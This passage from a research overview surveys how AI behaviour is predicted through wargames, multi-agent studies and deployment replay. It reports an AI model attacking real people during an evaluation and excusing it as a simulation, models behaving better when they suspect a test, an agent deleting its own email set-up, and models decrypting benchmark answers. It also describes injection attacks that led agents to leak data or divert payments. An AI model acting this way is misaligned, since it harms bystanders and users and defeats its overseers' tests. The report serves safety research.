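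This is a good argument that the models weren't repeating the events of 1962, but they may have been repeating what strategists wrote about such events. Gemini explained its erratic moves in terms close to those of Thomas Schelling, the economist who argued that seeming irrational can be an advantage in a crisis. Payne treats this as a sign of strategic understanding, while on Panda and Reddie's account, training on Schelling would be expected to produce it. Gradually changing the facts of the scenario wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a strategic theory applies to imaginary countries as easily as to real ones.

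### No nuclear war to compare with

Engineers could check simulated pilots against radar recordings, and economists could compare a simulated flash crash with a real one. Nobody can check a simulated nuclear exchange against a real one, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Eighty years without such a war show only that the yearly risk was below about 3.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence and assuming the risk was constant. This estimate uses the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths.

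Payne also points out that people have observed only crises that ended without nuclear use, so the taboo against it may look stronger than it is. If so, the models' readiness to use battlefield nuclear weapons might be closer to human behaviour than it seems. The historical record can't confirm or exclude this, because it contains no crisis severe enough to break the taboo.

League and Dawson suggest three partial substitutes, though they accept that none solves the problem. Researchers could compare the models' choices with mathematically optimal play, with decisions in real crises at lower levels of conflict, or with human play in the same game. Optimal play is a poor guide to what frightened leaders would do, and comparison with real crises brings back the problem of recitation. Human play seems the most useful, and Lamparth and colleagues have shown that the comparison is feasible. But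 experts in a wargame know that nobody will die, so agreement with them would show only that the model plays like an expert in a game.

### Models as advisers

Panda and Reddie conclude that games between AI models provide data about the models but little about a nuclear crisis between human leaders. They would rather use language models to write scenarios, help umpires and analyse the discussions afterwards. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that the most stabilising use of advanced AI is to help leaders explore where escalation tends to run out of control.

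League and Dawson agree about what the data describe but consider it worth knowing, because officials will increasingly make decisions with AI. Payne made the same point to Axios: "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but armed forces already use such models to support decisions. A model's bias therefore matters even if no human shares it. If an AI adviser recommends escalation whenever the question includes a deadline, its users need to know this before a crisis, and a rival government would also want to know.

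The lack of data from a nuclear war is less of an obstacle for this purpose, since researchers can test the AI adviser itself if they use the same model, instructions and sources of information as the officials. Payne's three models with their imaginary biographies don't meet that condition. A model that recognises the exercise as a test may also behave differently in a real crisis.

How much harm bad advice does depends on how people use it. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials under pressure may come to follow a model's advice with little thought, which would in effect leave the decision to the model. Experienced officials might instead discount advice that always points the same way. None of these games can show which is more likely, because no human player received advice from a model.

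The Taiwan Strait game could be adapted to test whether an AI adviser changes human teams' choices, by giving an adviser to half the teams and comparing them with the other half. With 24 teams in each group, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 14 percentage points. An experiment of that size could easily miss an increase from 30 to 45 per cent in the share of teams opening fire, and detecting it reliably would take several hundred teams of experts.

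## Staging encounters between AI agents

Researchers can study how language models will treat each other by running the same models that companies deploy. For example, an engineer who wonders how a customer's shopping agent will deal with a restaurant's sales agent can connect the two and read the conversation. This avoids an objection to wargames, where a language model usually stands in for a person and critics doubt that it behaves like one. It also avoids a step needed in traffic simulation, where engineers have to build a model of a driver from traffic recordings.

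The model is only one part of an agent, however, and the engineer still has to make up the rest. Somebody has to write each agent's instructions, decide which tools it can use and what it remembers from earlier encounters, and give it something to gain or lose. These choices matter, as in the wargame where fewer than 50 extra words in the prompt put an end to a model's nuclear strikes. The engineer also has to choose the mix of agents. If 100 agents can each run one of five models, there are

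C(104, 4) ≈ 4.6 million

possible mixes, counting only how many agents run each model and ignoring their instructions.

### A market, a company network and two chat servers

Three recent studies differ mainly in how much the researchers had to invent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) invented the customers, the businesses, the prices and nearly everything else except the models. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where each agent already acted for a real person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual computers and email accounts, and invited 20 researchers to try to break the agents.

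| Setting | Agents | Duration | Models | What the agents could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated market | Up to 100 for customers and 300 for businesses | Five runs of each experiment | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, several small open models | Search, send messages, make offers, pay |
| Company network | More than 100 | Always on, with weeks of history before the attacks | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5 | Post in a forum, vote on posts, send messages, trade |
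| Two chat servers | Six | Two weeks | Kimi K2.5 (four agents), Claude Opus 4.6 (two agents) | Chat, send email, run programs, change their own instructions |

### Shoppers that take the first offer

In the simulated market, each customer wants one to three dishes or services and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents and accepts an offer. Bansal and colleagues measure its success by the customer's utility,

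U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal costs $10 on average. An agent that pays $9 at a suitable restaurant gains its customer $11, while one that pays $9 at a restaurant without the requested parking loses its customer $9.

When the agents received a list of the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. The models did less well when they had to search for themselves. Returning 100 search results instead of three cut total utility by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

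Every model also strongly preferred the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10 to 30 times, though when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, the first offer was only 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. They suspect this preference partly explains the harm done by longer lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

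A test with one shopping agent and one restaurant could not reveal a preference for the earliest offer, because there would be only one offer. This preference doesn't hurt the customer when all the offers are equally good, but it means a restaurant would win more orders by answering a second sooner than by cutting its prices. The experiments can't show whether businesses would compete on speed, because neither side learned from earlier sales.

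Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by using false credentials, invented reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two of the small open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the cheating business.

### Failures that spread through a network

On Microsoft's internal platform, the researchers looked for failures that require several agents. In one test, they sent an agent a message that induced it to disclose private data and pass the message on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their activity limits. It used over 100 model calls at the owners' expense. In a later Microsoft article, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026)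 wrote that such messages had spread through more than 100 agents. The whole platform had that many agents, but the original report mentions only the six.

In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and got a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which added invented evidence. The accuser wrote 108 of the comments. One agent objected to the whole discussion and received more downvotes than upvotes.

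Agents were also poor at judging where information came from. When three accounts controlled by one attacker vouched for each other, many agents treated this as independent confirmation and disclosed private information. In another test, an attacker obtained a person's medical details through an unsuspecting intermediary agent, and the victim's messages contained no trace of the attacker. Owners usually want their agents to pass on colleagues' requests, so testing a single agent would hardly expose the danger.

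Without being asked, a few agents began to warn the others about suspicious messages, and one wrote a post on privacy that became one of the most popular on the platform. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. The post's effect is hard to judge because Microsoft Research does not report attack success rates from before and after it, and there was no similar network without the post for comparison.

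An attack on a live platform is also hard to repeat under the same conditions, because the agents remember the first run or have read about it. To do so, researchers would have to save every agent's memory beforehand and restore it afterwards.

### Agents that confirm each other's mistakes

Shapira and colleagues describe two agents that reached the right conclusion through a faulty check. A researcher emailed the agents, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the chat account, which an impostor would have controlled. Each then became more confident because the other agreed, although the agreement added no evidence because both had relied on the same account. They would probably have rejected the story even if it had been true.

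Another agent mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare notes with the supposed copy. A different agent identified the mistake but did nothing about it, and the confusion lasted about six minutes.

At a researcher's request, two agents also answered each other's messages for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens (words or word fragments), or fewer than 7,000 a day, which costs very little, but neither had a rule for stopping. The researchers designed this test after an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless conversation, when a person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

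The agents' readiness to share information brought both benefits and risks. One taught another how to download research papers, and one warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and both then became more careful. But an agent also passed on, unprompted, a set of rules that an attacker could rewrite at will.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and didn't try to measure how often they occur. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from their cases, because they didn't document every unsuccessful attack. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, and the scheduled tasks meant to let the agents act on their own often failed to run. The study is therefore better evidence of how people can trigger failures among agents than of what agents do when left alone.

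### Stopping agents and corrupting messages

Engineers can also cause faults deliberately. Operators of large online services have long shut down some of their servers at random to check that the rest keep working, a practice called chaos engineering. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) applied this practice to teams of language-model agents by stopping agents at random and by replacing, deleting or shuffling words in the agents' instructions or in the messages between them. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each team, running GPT-4.1 mini, completed when developing software with a graphical interface.

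| Team | No faults | Agents stopped | Instructions corrupted | Messages corrupted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| C+I | 68.1 | 4.5 | 19.3 | 47.4 | 1.6 |
| AgentVerse | 66.5 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 37.9 | 26.4 |
| EvoMAC | 72.8 | 48.0 | 52.2 | 63.7 | 24.4 |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 67.9 | 65.7 |

The five teams are within nine percentage points of one another without faults, but range from 0 to 66 per cent with all three kinds of fault. A developer who tested them only under normal conditions would have little idea which could withstand a fault.

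A simple model helps explain the collapse. If five agents work in sequence and each stops with probability 0.2, the chain finishes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If each agent has one spare, a step fails only if both the agent and its spare stop, and the chain's probability of finishing rises to 0.96⁵, or about 82 per cent.

MA-Mesh provides such spares. It gives each agent a monitor that checks whether other agents' work meets its agent's needs and requests corrections when it doesn't. If an agent doesn't respond, or repeatedly fails the check, another program replaces it. On web-development tasks with all three kinds of fault, MA-Mesh completed 50 per cent. It completed 18 per cent without the checks, 4 per cent without the replacements, and none without either.

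Spare agents help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the originals. If all the agents depend on one company's model, an outage at that company stops the spares too. Lee and colleagues also assume that the monitors and the program that supplies replacements always work. Their agents belong to one team with one task, whereas in a market or a conflict nobody can replace a rival's agent.

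Fault injection measures how much damage a fault does once it occurs. To find out how many failures the faults would add in real use, an engineer also needs their frequency. If at most one kind of fault occurs at a time, the added failure rate is

Σ P(fault k) × (fall in success rate under fault k),

summed over the kinds of fault, with the probabilities taken from records of outages and errors. Suppose that stoppages as severe as those in the table affect one job in 1,000. MetaGPT would then fail about 0.6 more jobs in every 1,000, on top of the 295 that it fails anyway. Its owner would be unlikely to notice so small an increase in ordinary use, even though the team almost always fails when such a stoppage occurs.

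### Partners an agent has never met

An agent may do well in staged encounters because it has adapted to its particular partners. Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves played very well together. They did much worse with a program that imitated human players, because they had settled on routines that the new partner didn't share.

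*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this problem into a standard test. It separates the *substrate* (the map and the rules) from the *background population* (the other agents). Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents never meet the background population before the test. Because the agents already know the substrate, a drop in performance is probably due to the background population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this separation.

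Leibo and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its driverless cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Melting Pot therefore has several kinds of test. In *visitor mode*, the agents under test are outnumbered by strangers and have to fit in with them. In *resident mode*, they are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. A third test fills every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. The main score is the average reward of the m agents under test,

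(1/m) Σ Rᵢ,

which leaves out the strangers' rewards. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording those separately. A fleet of cars could improve its own score by forcing everyone else to give way, and only the strangers' rewards would reveal it.

The first version had more than 80 scenarios, each with two to sixteen players. Unexpectedly, agents that had learned to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse with strangers than agents that had learned to maximise their own reward.

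The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2, and developed them in public scenarios such as haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike or negotiating an alliance between two villages. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios with partners they hadn't met. The best agents also played with one another.

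The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scenarios that required persuading others or discouraging antisocial behaviour were among the hardest. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have tuned them too closely to the public scenarios. The new scenarios also changed the time, the place and the number of players, so unfamiliar partners may account for only part of the drop. Gemma 2 is also an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

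Huang and colleagues provide newer evidence from a negotiation between two agents. A seller has ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so both benefit from any price in between. When GPT-5.1 played both sides 1,000 times, neither side ever accepted a losing deal. Huang and colleagues then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects, to generate about 30,000 odd negotiating strategies for the buyer. Some of these, such as citing made-up legal or technical limits on the price, got the seller to accept less than $4 a bean.

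By the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, 1,000 deals without a loss show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of losing deals is below 0.3 per cent. But this holds only when the partner is another copy of GPT-5.1 without special instructions, as it was in those deals. A developer who relied on the figure would have been badly prepared for a buyer with more unusual methods.

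### Whether staged encounters can replace experience

Developers lack deployment feedback on crises between agents, and staged encounters might supply what is missing. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. The models in the staged encounters are the ones that companies will deploy.
2. Their partners are representative of the agents they will meet.
3. The pressures on them are realistic.
4. The encounters cover enough unusual situations.
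5. Developers can therefore learn from staged encounters what they would otherwise have to learn from real ones.

A developer needs all four of these premises to conclude that a group of agents is safe, but can find faults without some of them.

The studies best support the premise about models, since they mostly used models that customers could already buy or download. But the results don't carry over from one model to another. Long lists of search results hardly affected GPT-4o but badly affected Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation that worked on GPT-4o. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests for every new model, though they have the advantage over deployment of being able to do so before its release. Some weaknesses persist, and Huang and colleagues mention forthcoming work that found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4.

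The evidence that the partners are representative is much weaker. Bansal and colleagues made up their businesses. The agents on Microsoft's platform had real owners, but all their models came from OpenAI. Shapira and colleagues used models from two developers but kept them on separate chat servers, so the agents that reassured or confused one another were running the same model. None of these studies shows how different developers' agents interact over weeks of regular contact, which carmakers also need to know about each other's vehicles. Melting Pot and Concordia do test agents with unfamiliar partners, but the organisers supplied most of those partners.

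Competing companies could lend each other their agents for such tests, as the best Concordia entrants in effect did. Public platforms could help testers decide which mix of agents to use. According to Shapira and colleagues, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Its records might show which kinds of agent meet in practice, at least among those that people choose to send there.

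The pressures were realistic in some respects. Shapira and colleagues' agents had working email accounts and controlled their own machines. One agent wiped its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret. The secret stayed in the mailbox, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the set-up. Microsoft's agents had reputations to lose. But the attackers in both studies were researchers looking for faults. Criminals would presumably focus more on the most profitable attacks, and ordinary users wouldn't attack at all. The simulated market also had no repeat customers, who give a real business a reason to be honest. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

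As for unusual situations, the coffee-bean negotiation shows how much a large number of ordinary encounters can miss. Persistence also matters. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner of one of Shapira and colleagues' agents and failed, until one of them found a way that worked. There is a simple way to estimate how much a set of encounters has left undiscovered, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If N encounters reveal n₁ kinds of failure exactly once each, the probability that the next encounter reveals a new kind is roughly

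n₁ / N.

If 2,000 encounters reveal 30 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, a new kind should turn up about once in the next 170 encounters. This estimate assumes that the next encounters come from the same source as the earlier ones. The same calculation would have given an estimate of zero for GPT-5.1's 1,000 deals with itself, which revealed no failures.

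## Models that recognise a test and the replay of real use

A staged encounter predicts what a model will do in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. That is doubtful for models with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a probable test. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate a when it takes a situation for a test, and at rate b when it takes the situation for real. If it suspects a test in a share t of simulated runs and a share u of real ones, the simulated rate differs from the real rate by

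(t − u)(a − b).

The error disappears if simulations look no more like tests than real use does (t = u), or if suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour (a = b). In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

### Drama as a clue

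A simulated crisis is harder to pass off as real use than a simulated ordinary task, because real crises are so rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a test, and that a nuclear crisis occurs in one test in 100 but only one real conversation in ten million. Ten billion conversations would then include about 10,000 staged crises and 1,000 real ones. A model that knew these frequencies would be right to put the probability that any nuclear crisis it met was a test at 91 per cent. More authentic maps and telegrams wouldn't change this, since a real crisis would have them too.

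According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the clear cases where the model said it suspected a test came mainly from scenarios designed to suggest one and from the most extreme scenarios, including one in which the model learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it.

Newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes findings from the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests. In one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, so 96 per cent is an upper limit on t for that test, at least to the extent that the model's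 reasoning reveals its beliefs.

Models can also tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They scored each model by AUROC, which is roughly the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

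A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real events as part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security incident at the institute in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with something the victims rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. A model that takes dramatic events as a sign of a test could make this mistake in a real crisis, when it would do the most harm.

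Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its belief in a simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By that standard, an analyst shouldn't dismiss a nuclear strike in a wargame just because the model wrote that it was only playing.

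### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a small experiment with two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. One added line told them that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If a model with Fable 5.2's two rates suspected a test in 90 per cent of simulated runs and 5 per cent of real ones, it would cheat in about 10 per cent of the simulation and 33 per cent of real use.

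Other evidence points the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real work at OpenAI. The models worked on long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

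These results may be compatible, because peralice's added line revealed something about the purpose of the test as well as its existence. But an engineer can't correct for good behaviour under observation by subtracting a standard allowance if a − b is negative for one model and positive for another.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that benchmark results can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

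Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unspoken suspicion of a test. According to cheema, awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much these choices changed, or in which direction, so a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

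Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make t equal to u by building its simulations from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

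1. The engineers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives them a *prefix*, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
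4. Another language model, with fixed instructions, checks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After the release, the engineers apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

A recorded user can't react to anything new. Deployment Simulation largely avoids this problem by stopping after one reply. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

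They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three predecessors. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

The replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real use to GPT-5.2, which Williams and colleagues used to measure awareness. In the table, "reasoning about oversight" means that the model discussed in its written reasoning how others might supervise or grade it.

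| Source of the conversation | GPT-5.2 labels it a test when asked | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 29% |

Because t and u are so close, the error from evaluation awareness should be small even if suspicion strongly affects behaviour. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised the ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. Removing those cues may help less with larger models, which rely more on context according to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026).

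Replay may also give a model a clue that it is being tested, because an older model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. When Li and colleagues had models regenerate up to the last nine messages of real conversations, traces of the original author still affected how test-like the conversations seemed. OpenAI took conversations from one model and replayed them on another in the same series, so the traces were probably faint. The traces would be a greater concern for a developer that replayed another company's conversations.

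### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day.

In the main result, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses real prompts which have caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13 (54 per cent). The 13 cases come from three releases and include only categories of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

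Three of the five cases that make up the gap concern extremism. Challenging Prompts produced no extremist replies from any model, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction right, disallowed content, changes of 1.5 times or more | 12 of 13 | Challenging Prompts, 7 of 13 |
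| Direction right, disallowed content, all changes | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts, 16 of 27 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's real rate, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | Challenging Prompts, 3 of 9 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's real rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | Previous model's rate, 9 of 20 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's real rate, changes of 1.5 times or more | 8 of 11 | Previous model's rate, 3 of 11 |

Across all 20 categories, the simulation hardly beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. It did slightly worse on the average score that Williams and colleagues had registered as their main test. It did better where rates changed a lot, which are the cases that matter most for safety, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

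OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a modest median error, a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

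To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. Any difference from its real replies then had to come from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

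Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but chats with a person probably change less from year to year than agents' work does.

### Simulating the tools

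Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other programs. If a new model repeated an old task on live systems, it could cause the damage that the engineers want to predict. But without working tools, the replay would stop at the model's first command.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, replaying work done with GPT-5.4 to predict the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The model that simulated the tools had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and a read-only connection to network services.

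To measure realism, they asked a GPT-5.4-based judge to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. However, the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, as an agent in an unfamiliar crisis may well do.

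### The rarest behaviour that replay can detect

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 drew on a sample of about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If each conversation gets one reply, a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 replies has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample, by the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. It would have to occur about once in 67,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

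A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in such a sample and a 12 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1.3 million. It would occur about 100 times in a billion real replies.

An audit may miss a new kind of failure that appears only once. When Williams and colleagues audited the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed they would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that the audit could rule out only those with rates above about one in 35,000 (0.00286 per cent).

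They suggest importance sampling, which could reveal rare failures in situations that the records contain but can't supply a situation that has never occurred. If no conversation in the records comes from a bank run among AI agents, the simulation won't contain one either, however many replies the engineers generate.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A single safe reply gives little information about how close the model came to an unsafe one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance p that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate p by generating many replies or by using the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a p of one in a million.

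They then ask how high p would be for the worst query in a much larger set. First they convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. For many kinds of distribution, statistical theory predicts that the highest scores increase in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

A simplified version uses two of the ten points. Suppose that, among 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous has a p of 10⁻⁴. The first represents the worst of 100 queries and the second the worst of 1,000, so a tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a p of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The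 model could therefore reply safely to all 1,000 test queries and still fail about once in every 60 attempts at the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on automatically generated requests for instructions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two older Claude models and their untuned versions, they used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Their forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

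The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The line depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can tilt it considerably. Those ten may also not be extreme enough to show the shape of the distribution's far end.

The method assumes that the test queries and future ones come from the same distribution. It can therefore estimate how the worst of 100,000 similar requests would turn out, which can't be done by replaying 1,000 of them. But a crisis changes the requests. If a savings agent has been answering questions about interest rates, its ten most dangerous queries are little help in predicting what it will do when thousands of other agents are withdrawing money.

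### Replaying an encounter between several agents

To replay an encounter between AI agents, engineers would need to restore every agent's messages, memory, tools and money to the same moment, but separate companies hold these records. OpenAI's study also left out traffic from business accounts and from other companies' software, where many of the agents that deal with one another probably operate.

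The other agents would also have to react to the new model. If, in one exchange out of ten, it departed enough from the old one's behaviour to change what the others would do, only about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰) of the recordings would still be valid after 20 exchanges. The engineers would have to run the other agents too, with their real models and instructions, or have a language model imitate them as it imitated the tools. An imitation could copy recorded reactions to familiar actions, but its reactions to unfamiliar ones would be guesses.

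A new release might also change the situations in which agents meet. In the chat study, old prefixes were a good guide because people kept asking for roughly the same things. If a company gives a new model to a million trading agents on the same day, their combined behaviour may change prices, and the old recordings would then contain outdated prices.

Engineers could add a shock, such as a sudden fall in prices, to a recording of ordinary use and let all the agents continue from there. But a dramatic shock would give the models a reason to suspect a test. A small disturbance would be less conspicuous, and the agents might turn it into a crisis themselves, though most such replays would presumably end without one.

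## Where simulations depart from reality and how they are checked

Engineers use the term *reality gap* for the difference between what happens in a simulation and what would happen in the real situation. A simulation can be realistic in one respect and badly wrong in another. OpenAI's replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real use, but one forecast based on them was wrong by a factor of 21, probably because different software had generated the replies.

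### Four kinds of realism

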